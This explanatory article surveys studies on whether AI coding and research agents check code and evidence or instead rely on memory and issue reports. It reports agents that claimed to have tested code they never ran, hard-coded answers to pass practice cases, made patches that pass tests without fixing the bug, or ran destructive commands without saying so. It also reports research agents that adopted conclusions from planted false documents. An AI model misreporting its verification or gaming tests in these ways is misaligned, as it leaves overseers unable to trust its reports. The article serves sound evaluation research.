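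According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, so memory is unlikely to explain all of its advantage.

Unpublished flaws are the cleanest test because there is no advisory to restate or remember. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), models searched a December 2025 version of the Windows kernel. They found only 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed over the next nine months, but one set of runs also found 125 distinct flaws that still crashed the September 2026 version. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws.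 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws but did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges.

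## Do coding agents check the code or repeat the issue report?

A coding agent usually starts from an issue report, in which a user describes a bug. The agent can search the repository (the folder that holds the software's files), run commands and edit the code. It then submits a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the bug, along with a message saying what it did. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark for this work, grades each patch by running tests. It has 2,294 issues from popular open-source projects, 500 of which form a manually checked subset called SWE-bench Verified.

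An agent can't pass these tests just by rewording the issue. But a passing patch doesn't show that the agent found the fault by inspecting the code. The issue may point to the faulty function, or the agent may remember the fix, because the projects and their past repairs are public. The tests grade only the patch, so if the agent writes in its message that it tested its work, an evaluator has to check the log of its commands to see whether that is true.

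### Recalling a fix without the repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much models could recall about SWE-bench Verified without opening any files. Human experts split each issue into pieces and ordered them from general to specific. The model first saw the issue's ID and a few pieces, and the experts revealed more in each round. After every round, they checked whether the model had produced details of the real fix that the prompt had not yet contained. They sorted the results into four levels:

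- nothing relevant
- the files or functions that the fix changes
- the logic of the fix
- actual content of the patch or its tests.

Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the issues and reached the last level on more than 18%.

The lower levels are weaker evidence of memorisation. A programmer who knows Django, a widely used web framework, could often guess which file handles a certain feature without having seen the bug, and could sometimes work out a simple fix from the description. A model might do the same. Guessing the lines of a particular patch is much harder. The 65% therefore probably reflects both memorised fixes and general knowledge of the projects, and the 18% is a better measure of memorised fixes alone.

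Chen and colleagues cite *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) as showing that models can exploit stable associations between an issue's description and the location of the relevant code.

### The same bug under different names

A model that could recall a fix may still find the fault by reading the code. To test how much agents depend on familiar code, Chen and colleagues changed the repositories in four ways that preserve the program's behaviour, including the bug:

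1. **Reword the issue.** One language model rewrites it, and a second checks that no essential information is missing.
2. **Change the names.** The project's folders, files, classes and functions all get new names. For example, QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, and "Query" then becomes "Ledger" in other names too. The real files stay as they are, while a program translates what the agent reads and types.
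3. **Reorder the code.** Functions and classes appear in a different order within their files.
4. **Rewrite the code near the bug.** The new version does the same thing in a different form.

For the last two, they kept a changed repository only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests that exposed the bug still failed. All four are null edits to software, so an agent that relies only on reading the code should do about as well as before. The table shows the percentage of issues solved.

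| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | Code reordered | Code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

With all four changes, the pass rate fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for models tested on all 500 issues. Gemini's fell by 14.4 points, but this is not comparable with the other results because Gemini was tested only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of leakage.

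Changing the names hurt performance the most. The agents also took 62–116% more actions with all four changes in place, and in the two models Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the repository. In one Django issue, the framework was overwriting a user-defined method, get_FOO_display(). The agent inspected the code in both versions of the repository, but in the original it already knew where to look. It searched for the method name in the right folder, found the faulty line almost at once and finished in 37 actions. In the changed repository, it listed the files, searched the source code and the tests, and built a small reproduction of the bug. It submitted the same patch, but took 217 actions.

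Familiarity may not be the only reason for the drops. The name QuerySet suggests to any programmer that the object holds the results of a query, while LedgerSuite is misleading, so even an agent that had never seen Django would lose useful information. To test whether the changes simply make the work harder, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 110 issues from after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them with or without the changes, and it took only 8% more actions with the changes, compared with 76% more on the older issues.

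This supports the familiarity explanation, but it is a small control with a single model. The 17.27% pass rate is 19 of 110 issues. If the rate had fallen in the same proportion as on the older issues, the model would have solved 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size. The control also can't separate memory of a particular bug from general knowledge of a famous project, because newer issues may come from projects the model knows less well.

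The experiment was designed to detect recall, and it provides little evidence about restatement. The program changes names in both the code and the issue, so a report that identified the faulty function still does. Rewording the issue removed some inessential details but kept everything the agent needed, and it hardly affected the pass rate. To find out whether agents follow the report instead of the code, an evaluator has to give them an incorrect report.

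### When the report is wrong

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) list six situations in which agents tend to act on invented or misread information. In one, the instruction is ambiguous, incomplete or misleading, and the agent can discover this only by interacting with its environment. Their sources for this category include SWE-bench. Because runs vary, they freeze a run just before the decision of interest and ask the model for its next action. A judge then decides whether that action is faithful to the instructions, the history of the run and what the agent can currently observe.

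This design would suit an issue report that suggests the wrong cause. Suppose a report says that an exported table is missing rows because the parser drops blank lines. The agent opens the parser and sees that it keeps blank lines. If the evaluator freezes the run at that point, an agent that follows the evidence will look for another cause, while one that follows the report will edit the parser anyway.

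*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) tested an extreme case, in which the reported bug was already gone. The correct response was to report the mismatch and submit no changes. Eight models were given repair tasks from ten Python repositories, with up to 80 steps per task. The study counted an agent as having enough evidence if it successfully ran something related to the issue before changing any source code. Unrelated tests didn't count.

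| Model | Gathered enough evidence | Reported the mismatch and changed nothing | Stopped by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 15% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96% | 16% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 0% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 9% | 30% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 82% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 78% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 0% | 1% |

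Agents gathered the evidence in about 84% of all 812 runs, but ended with the correct response in only 10.7%. Step limits explain part of the gap for some models, since a run that hits the limit has no final report. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 99% of its runs and never gave the correct response, so step limits explain almost none of its gap.

The scoring gives no credit to an agent that says the bug is gone but also submits a change, so more than 10.7% of the runs may have mentioned the mismatch. Running the code once without seeing the bug doesn't prove that the bug is absent, and an agent might reasonably think it had failed to reproduce the problem, but then it should say so. The result is still good evidence that agents often continue with the task as described after obtaining evidence against the description.

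A user can also make a false claim directly. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested agents in small repositories where a user insisted on something that the documentation contradicted. It covered 14 combinations of models and agent software, with six replies from each. Codex CLI went along with the claim without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's own Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode, so the software around the model may also matter. These counts exclude replies in which an agent pointed out the contradiction and then complied. That seems fair, since a user may have good reasons to overrule the documentation.

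### Checking "I tested it" against the log

When an agent says that its work passes the tests, an evaluator can check the claim in four steps:

1. Find the test command in the log.
2. Read its output to confirm that the tests started and passed.
3. Check that the agent didn't edit the relevant code afterwards.
4. Check that the tests ran the real code and covered the behaviour in question.

The third step is easy to overlook. Signed tool receipts can prove that a test ran and what it returned, but the test may have run on an earlier version of the code.

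*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the records of their runs. The agents had to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In the creation tasks they started from nothing, and in the optimisation tasks they tried to raise the score of a working agent. Wang and colleagues counted a report as unsupported only if the agent's actions, its files or the feedback it had received contradicted it, so failing the hidden tests later was not enough.

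| | Creation | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 25 |
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports claiming completion | 23 | 17 |
| – contradicted by the record | 6 | 3 |
| Reports admitting partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| – contradicted by the record | 0 | 0 |

The nine contradicted reports are 15% of all 61 reports and 23% of the 40 that claimed completion. These rates are rough because there are so few reports, and they leave out claims that the record neither confirms nor contradicts.

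In four of the six contradicted creation reports, the agent said its code worked but had never run the final version. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program for repairing repositories produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The agent may well have made what it thought was a harmless edit after its last test. Qwen3.6's claim is harder to excuse. It called its web-research agent validated, with all citations working, one round after a judge had scored both practice cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

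A report can also describe real work that is missing from the delivered version. In one optimisation run, GPT-5.5 described improvements to how its program read input and wrote files. It had made them in the fourth round, but the benchmark delivered the third-round version because it had scored higher in practice. In that version, the relevant file was identical to the one GPT-5.5 had started with.

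The agents that the coding agents built made false claims too. In 13 of 33 runs from a third group of tasks, where coding agents added features to existing products, the resulting product reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. This figure isn't comparable to the 9 of 61, because it covers claims made by the built agents rather than the coding agents, and because a run counted if any of its six test cases contained a contradiction.

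Parikh also compared each agent's final message with its log of commands, looking for three faults: claiming that tests pass without having run any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files while saying almost nothing. Gemini CLI committed at least one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2 of 18, while most of the 14 configurations never did. The published counts combine the three faults, so they don't show how often an agent invented a test result.

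In *Knowing When to Stop*, agents had to state, when submitting their work, whether they had verified it. In 5,674 runs, they said they had. To accept such a claim, Chen, Zhao and colleagues required a successful, relevant run on the delivered version of the code in the real project. They could settle only 54 of the claims, finding 37 supported and 17 contradicted. The audit shows that false claims occur but gives almost no information about how often, because the 54 are less than 1% of the total and may not be typical. The share of false claims could be anywhere from 0.3%, if all the unsettled claims were true, to 99.35%, if they were all false.

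Agents also leave out what they did or didn't verify. In another part of the study, agents could ask a human for help when they were blocked by a fault in their environment, such as source files they had no permission to edit. A judge read 3,149 of these requests and found that 99.7% fully described the obstacle, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, including what it had already changed and tested. The judge saw only the task and the request, so it could rate whether the information was there but couldn't check whether it was true.

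### What a passing test establishes

Even a truthful report that the tests passed may be weak evidence that the code is correct. Let c be the share of an agent's patches that are correct, and m the share of its wrong patches that pass its tests anyway. If every correct patch passes, then:

P(correct | tests pass) = c ÷ (c + (1 − c)m)

Suppose 80% of the patches are correct and all of those pass the tests. If 90% of the wrong patches also pass, a pass raises the probability that a patch is correct only from 80% to 82%. If 10% of them pass, the probability rises to 98%. The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends on the share of wrong patches the tests would catch, which can't be determined from a log of passing tests.

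Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, examined several patches in detail to see what their tests had established. In one Django issue, a wrapper around an output stream ignored requests to flush it, meaning to send any waiting text immediately. The relevant test does the following:

1. Write "Working..." to the wrapper.
2. Flush the wrapper.
3. Write "OK".
4. Check that the underlying stream received a flush at some point.

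A small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, changed the wrapper so that every write also flushed the stream, but left the flush command broken. The test passed because the two writes had caused flushes. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before step 2 and looked for a new one, the patch failed. The patched wrapper also crashed on output streams that can't be flushed, which had worked before. Another small model, Devstral, repaired the flush command. The original test failed before each model's patch and passed after it, so its results didn't distinguish the good repair from the bad one.

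Other cases were cruder. One Devstral edit broke a function that the test program needed to start, so neither of the two requested test suites reached its tests. The agent still claimed to have fixed the bug. In five cases from a public collection of agent runs, the agent tested its idea on a script that imitated part of the real program. The scripts passed on both the original, faulty code and the patched code, so passing was no evidence that the patch worked. All five patches failed Gao's checks on the real program.

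Running a new test on the unrepaired code first would expose such scripts, since a useful test for a bug should fail there. But the flush test does fail there and still passes with a bad patch, so an evaluator also needs to know which operation made the test pass.

Gao's repair examples come mostly from two small models, and Gao doesn't estimate how common these problems are. In some of the other cases, an agent could have caught the mistake by running more of the project's existing tests.

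A related experiment tested how well models interpret test records. Two models read the records of 16 checks. Some records were missing, and the issue text was included only some of the time. All 122 verdicts the models gave were correct, but 16 of their 128 outputs misreported facts about the tests, and another 11 claimed more than the records supported.

Passing practice cases from the prompt can be especially weak evidence that code works. In *AgentSWE*, the coding agents could see two practice cases for each creation task, while the hidden cases covered more of the written requirements. Eleven runs ended with practice scores of at least 90 out of 100 but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. In one of these runs, Qwen3.6 restated its prompt in code by writing a database program that looked for phrases from the two practice requests and ran queries prepared for them. The program scored 96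 in practice and failed all six hidden cases, five of them within a hundredth of a second because it didn't recognise the request.

### Agents as judges of finished code

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how often agents submit mistakes that their own tests have missed. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left by the previous request. It submits when it believes the work is done. Hidden tests then check the result, but the agent never learns the outcome.

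The ten models completed an average of 95% of requests when given one at a time. Within the chains, they completed 66–84%, and on average only 51% of chains ended with all the hidden tests passing. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents relied on their own tests when submitting work, but these tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake, so m in the formula above was close to 1. For nearly all the models, the most common mistake was breaking something the request hadn't mentioned, which tests covering only the new feature would miss.

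Agents seldom corrected these mistakes in later requests, repairing only 14–33% of the failing tests. They also failed about twice as often on requests that started from broken code as on those that started from working code. This is partly because the requests after a mistake tend to be harder. But when agents attempted the same requests on the developers' own code, they still failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often.

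Asking another agent to review the code did not solve the problem. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. Every wrong one had a correct counterpart, written by the same model for the same request. With equal numbers of each:

Accuracy = ½ × (share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted)

A reviewer that accepts everything therefore scores 50%, and the models averaged 53%. Seven of the models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The reviewers told the wrong version from the correct one in only 4–19% of the pairs.

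The wrong implementations were a difficult sample because an agent had already decided each one was finished. Reviewers would probably do better on a mixture that included obvious mistakes. But agents are most likely to catch obvious mistakes themselves, so the result is relevant to anyone who hopes a second agent will catch what the first one missed.

Information from outside helped more. Agents repaired 8–30% of newly failing tests during the next request without any message, and 28–60% when they received a message that verification had failed and had one chance to make repairs. A fresh start without the message did not help. Cuadron and Gupta also found that, for GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong.

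## Do research agents learn from their searches and experiments?

Research agents gather evidence by searching documents or running experiments. They often have an answer before they start, because their training covered much of what people ask them to investigate. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether agents find answers on the web or mainly use it to confirm answers they learned in training.

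### Search questions answered from memory

The study first tested six models without tools, as a no-evidence baseline, on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, whose questions require long web searches; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH; GAIA; and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of expert-level academic questions. Each model answered each question four times, and a question counted as solved if any of the four answers was right. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, these closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

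Search helped some models much more than others. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools and gained 28.5 points with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro started at 20.4% and gained 49.4 points. On HLE, three of the models gained less than 10 points.

The researchers then let agents search but removed the documents needed to answer the questions. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of about 100,000 documents. People have marked which of these documents support each answer. Without those documents, agents could find only pages that were irrelevant or that looked relevant but didn't help. Every model did worse than it had with no search tool, and the average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%.

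They also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. Suppose a question asks for a film made by two companies, one named after a budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. If the agent works out that the method is zero-based budgeting and searches for "Zero Based", the query counts as coming from the model. If it finds the second company's name on a web page and searches for that, the query counts as coming from retrieval. For every model tested, more than half the queries came from the model, and the share rose above 60% later in the run.

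Finally, they checked whether an agent that retrieved a document supporting the answer went on to use that evidence. They counted the evidence as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. The four models they report results for used it in only 25–32% of cases.

### Questions about the last 90 days

To test agents on facts they could not remember, the researchers built a new benchmark of 335 questions:

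1. They collected facts less than 90 days old from six constantly updated databases, covering news, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes.
2. They discarded widely reported events, which a model might learn about through later training, and facts that could still change, such as box-office totals.
3. Annotators wrote questions that take several steps to answer and include at least one clue based on a recent fact. They recorded every page that linked the question to the answer.
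4. Other people checked that the answer was correct and unique, and that older pages could not replace the recent ones. They also dropped any question that one of three testers solved within 30 minutes.

The answer itself doesn't have to be recent. For one question, the agent has to start from a software flaw disclosed in 2026, identify a similar flaw in another product, and give the year of that second flaw, which is 2020.

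Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new benchmark. With search, the eleven models scored 28–43%, which was 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. People found the two benchmarks about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. Agents had solved a cluster of BrowseComp questions in very few turns, but this cluster largely disappeared on the new benchmark.

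The table shows the six models from the test with missing documents, in percent.

| Model | Closed-book | Search, support removed | BrowseComp, with search | LiveBrowseComp, with search | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
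| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |

(The first two columns of scores are for BrowseComp-Plus and count a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. The next two are averages over single attempts.)

The researchers conclude that the models that relied most on memory had the largest drops in score. The table gives little support for this, since MiniMax M2.5 had almost twice the closed-book score of GLM 5.1 but dropped slightly less. Memory may still explain much of the drop. It can help a model with the intermediate steps of a question even when the model can't recall the final answer, and a closed-book score doesn't measure that help.

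BrowseComp rankings correlated less strongly with rankings on the new benchmark (0.74) than with rankings on BrowseComp-ZH (0.87). With only eleven models, that difference could be due to chance.

### Is confirming a memory a failure to search?

In the pattern that *LiveBrowseComp* calls "intrinsic knowledge dependence", agents guess from memory and use the web to confirm the guess. But checking a remembered answer also gathers evidence, as when the agent that knew PECAM1 was the marker measured it anyway. The search was useless as a check only if the agent would have given the same answer whatever the page contained.

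Tracing where queries come from can't show whether an agent learns from its searches, because a model can come up with a query itself and still get the answer from the results. In the film example, the agent uses ordinary reasoning to work out that the clue means zero-based budgeting, then searches for information it doesn't have.

The experiment with missing documents arguably suggests that agents do use what their searches return. An agent that ignored its searches would have kept its closed-book score of about 26%. Since the average fell to 6%, the searches must have changed many answers that would have been right. The researchers think a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when its search finds no support. But failing to find support in a large library is some evidence against an answer, and the agents didn't know that anyone had removed documents. Under Zhang and Li's evidence-grounded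 accuracy, changing an answer is an acceptable response to missing evidence.

The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to "avoid unsupported speculation". Some agents may have remembered the right answer and withheld it because they couldn't confirm it.

To separate these explanations, an evaluator would give the same instruction about guessing in both conditions. For each question the model can answer from memory, the evaluator would then record what it does after a fruitless search:

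| Response | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Repeats the remembered answer | It ignored the search, or reasonably trusted its memory |
| Says it can't determine the answer | It took the missing evidence into account |
| Gives a different, wrong answer | The remaining documents misled it |
| Never answers | It doesn't know when to stop searching |

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, ran a similar test on BrowseComp-Plus, but with questions that the models had answered wrongly from memory. They usually reminded each of four open models of its wrong answer, and they varied the passages it received. When the passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer, Gemma declined to answer in 58% of responses, Qwen3.5 in 42%, gpt-oss in 32% and Nemotron in under 1%. With no passages, Gemma declined in 9% and Qwen3.5 in 2%. The comparison is rough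 because about a quarter of the responses with passages came without a reminder. Still, unhelpful text seems to have made Gemma and Qwen3.5 much less willing to guess, which could produce low scores like those in the experiment with missing documents.

The models also relied less on their earlier answer as the evidence improved. When the reminder stated that answer confidently, the models repeated it in 95% of the answers they gave without passages, 82% with unhelpful passages, and 53% with partial evidence. Even when the passages contained the right answer, the reminder lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16 points.

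Agents with a search tool failed in other ways. When Pagadala and colleagues placed the decisive page first in the results, the agents often didn't open it. When the researchers put the decisive passage in the prompt, accuracy was 51 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22 points higher for Nemotron than with an unhelpful passage. Even with that passage, Nemotron used up its search budget and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. The low scores after documents were removed may therefore have several causes, and the importance of each may vary by model.

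*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with its library intact. On questions where only some agents found a document containing the answer, those that found it were usually right and the others almost never were. An agent that remembers a name can search for it and find the right document more easily, so a remembered answer may have led to the evidence. The result may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that agents answer from memory.

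GLM 5.1 used supporting evidence in only 24.7% of cases by the three-round measure, yet it answered 74% of the questions correctly in the test by Liu and colleagues. This casts doubt on the low rates of evidence use. An agent may retrieve the same document repeatedly, or need only one of several supporting documents, so it can base its answer on what it found without mentioning most of the evidence it retrieved.

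False documents also reduce scores. *DeepStress* (2026) used a simulator to make every relevant document incorrect. Scores on BrowseComp-Plus fell almost to zero, but agents still answered many questions correctly on HotpotQA, an older benchmark. The researchers suspect that the agents already knew those answers, and they recommend always running a no-search baseline on HotpotQA.

### How agents handle experimental results

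*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents that run experiments decide what to test and what the results mean. It covered more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, using three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each with two simple agent designs.

Four of the domains, including molecular simulation, mainly require the agent to carry out a known procedure, and a fifth requires it to plan a chemical synthesis. In the other three, the agent has to form and test hypotheses to identify a compound from its spectra, work out which metal ions are in a solution by adding reagents, or infer the layout of a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. In the metal-ion task, the solution is simulated from thermodynamic data and its volume is limited, so wasteful tests leave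 less of it for later ones.

To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate 626 trajectories in two passes. In the first, it labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on. In the second, it drew links between them, such as a test that produced a piece of evidence or evidence that contradicted a hypothesis. Every label and link had to include a quotation from the trajectory. A program then searched the resulting graphs for set patterns:

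| Pattern | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| Some evidence was never used | 68% |
| A hypothesis was never tested | 53% |
| No belief was ever revised | 71% |
| Evidence against a hypothesis led to a new one | 26% |
| Several independent tests supported one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% is the share of trajectories with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored, so longer investigations have more chances to count. The rate was 81% for Claude, which performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, and 35% for GPT-OSS. It was also higher in the procedural domains (82%) than in those that required hypotheses (60%), perhaps because procedures produce more routine output that needs no comment.

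The 26% figure has a similar problem, because an agent whose first hypothesis passes its tests has no reason to revise it. A more informative figure is the share of trajectories in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither revised it nor proposed an alternative. This was 23% for Claude, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS.

Three experts reviewed the annotations of 25 trajectories and agreed with Claude on 95.7% of items. They appear to have judged only the labels and links Claude had made. If so, their agreement is little evidence of how many links Claude missed, and missed links make used evidence look unused.

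Individual cases are clearer. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. A tool returned 20 candidates, including the correct one. The agent wrote that it would check which ones matched the data, but turned to another calculation and then guessed structures one at a time. It later mentioned the list again and said it would focus on candidates with a methyl ester group, which the correct molecule has. But the next structure it tested, methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, has the formula C₁₆H₁₂O₂, so it couldn't have been a valid candidate.

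In another case, the agent understood the evidence but overrode it. Its proposed molecule should have produced a certain signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, reasoning that simulated spectra can contain errors.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents did better when they inherited part of an earlier run, including its tool calls, results and reasoning. In procedural tasks such as building a machine-learning model, inheriting one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. In chemical analysis, spectroscopy and synthesis planning, agents improved only when they inherited nearly the whole successful run.

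This suggests that a good start doesn't help much when the agent still has to choose and interpret the remaining tests. But the improvement from a nearly complete run is hard to interpret because the inherited reasoning may already have named the answer or come close to it. An agent could then restate that reasoning without learning anything from the results. Passing on only the tool calls and their outputs would distinguish learning from the results from restating the inherited reasoning.

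### Recording every change of belief

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, cite these findings as a reason to make agents record their beliefs. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a hypothesis, states what it predicts and gives a probability that it is true.
2. It runs a test and attaches the result to the hypothesis as supporting, refuting or inconclusive.
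3. For computed results, it certifies that the method and the result are sound. Without this, the software records the result but doesn't let the probability change.
4. It states a new probability and explains the change.
5. It can declare the hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above, and refuted only at 0.2 or below.

The software keeps every entry in a log that the agent can't overwrite. Under this protocol, an agent could still ignore a list of 20 molecules, but it couldn't change the probability of a hypothesis without naming a result.

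The researchers tested the protocol on three questions about which crystal structures are favoured in a fixed computer model of atomic forces, and why. The agent could not look up the model's behaviour, so it had to run calculations. In one investigation, it gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version with a probability of 0.58, and lowered that to 0.18.

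An ordinary planning agent with the same model, GPT-5.5, spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, 78% of the moves that followed a piece of evidence were belief updates. Some of this difference comes from the setup, since only the agent using the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi don't report whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions. *EvoSCM* (2026), a later system that also links hypotheses to predictions and experimental evidence, reports more accurate predictions than baseline agents in three domains, with fewer experiments.

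The protocol makes beliefs traceable, but the agent still decides whether its evidence is sound and how far each result should move the probability. Every hypothesis it initially rated above 0.7 ended up supported, so either the agent judged these hypotheses well from the start or it didn't test them hard enough. Hypotheses made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support, so they would typically count as supported unless new evidence lowered their probability below it.

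An evaluator could test which explanation is right by reversing some of the results cited in the log and checking whether the probabilities change accordingly. The protocol also depends on the agent attaching results to its hypotheses. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never did this.

### Citations in long reports

Deep research agents search many sources and write long reports with citations. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) checks these reports automatically. A language model extracts each statement that has a link, and the software downloads the linked page. The model then finds the most relevant passage and decides whether it agrees with the statement. For each statement without a link, two models with web access give three verdicts each, and the majority verdict is final.

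In July 2025, 79% of the cited statements in reports from OpenAI's Deep Research matched their sources, compared with 73% for Google's and 31% for the o3 model with basic search tools. These systems are now old, but the results illustrate the difference between a statement being true and a source supporting it. The uncited statements in OpenAI's reports were judged correct 96% of the time, but the agent could have recalled them from memory. A cited statement can also be true when its source doesn't support it.

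Checking only whether a source supports a claim can miss fabricated links, which make up 3–13% of cited web addresses according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and Huber, 2026) therefore tests separately whether a link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. For the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% were relevant, but only 39–77% of the claims passed the factual check. Accuracy on that check fell by about 42% on average in two models as the number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

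When one agent plans, others do the research and another writes the report, any of them can introduce an error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) has annotators compare each sentence of the report with the plan, research notes and source list that the writer received. If a sentence matches a research note but not the original web page, the researcher probably introduced the error. If it matches neither, the writer probably did.

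### When the sources are false

A report can pass all these citation checks and still reach a false conclusion. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 research tasks and added false documents to their search results. One task asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The false documents described a nonexistent feature of the chemistry program Gaussian that supposedly solves the problem automatically, and they included accuracy figures and a favourable review in a journal.

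The researchers tested two open research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. Without false documents, none of the reports endorsed the false conclusions. On average, 54.7% did when one false document was available, and 61.0% did when three were. Reports that only mentioned the false claim weren't counted. The conclusions depended on the evidence, since adding a single document was often enough to change them.

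They also measured how often the agents retrieved a false document. The share of reports that adopted the false conclusion is:

adoption = share that retrieved a false document × share of those that adopted its conclusion

With the model Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker retrieved a false document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76% of those, or 55% of all tasks. With Qwen3.5, it retrieved one in 98% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 51% of those, or 50% of all tasks. When WebThinker avoided the false conclusion, it was mostly because it had not retrieved the document with Intern-S1-Pro, and because it had rejected the document with Qwen3.5.

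Timing mattered more than the number of documents. Agents adopted the false documents' conclusions in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, and in 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. Late documents leave the agent little opportunity to find evidence against them. Documents written like research papers also succeeded more often (61.0% of cases) than those written like social media posts (37.5%).

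These rates don't show how often agents are misled on the real web, because the researchers wrote each document to fit its task. Some of the claims would also be hard for anyone to reject from ordinary search results, since few pages state that a software feature doesn't exist. But the models could identify the documents as false when that was all they had to do. The researchers kept a document only if five models with search tools, including the three that later ran the research systems, all judged it misleading.

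Asking for verification helped only partly. The researchers tested two measures on DeerFlow, an instruction to corroborate important claims and a second agent that checked the finished report. Depending on the model, 60–76% of reports adopted the false conclusion without these measures, compared with 15–62% when both were used. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination worked slightly worse than either measure alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

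## Do auditing agents learn about the model they audit?

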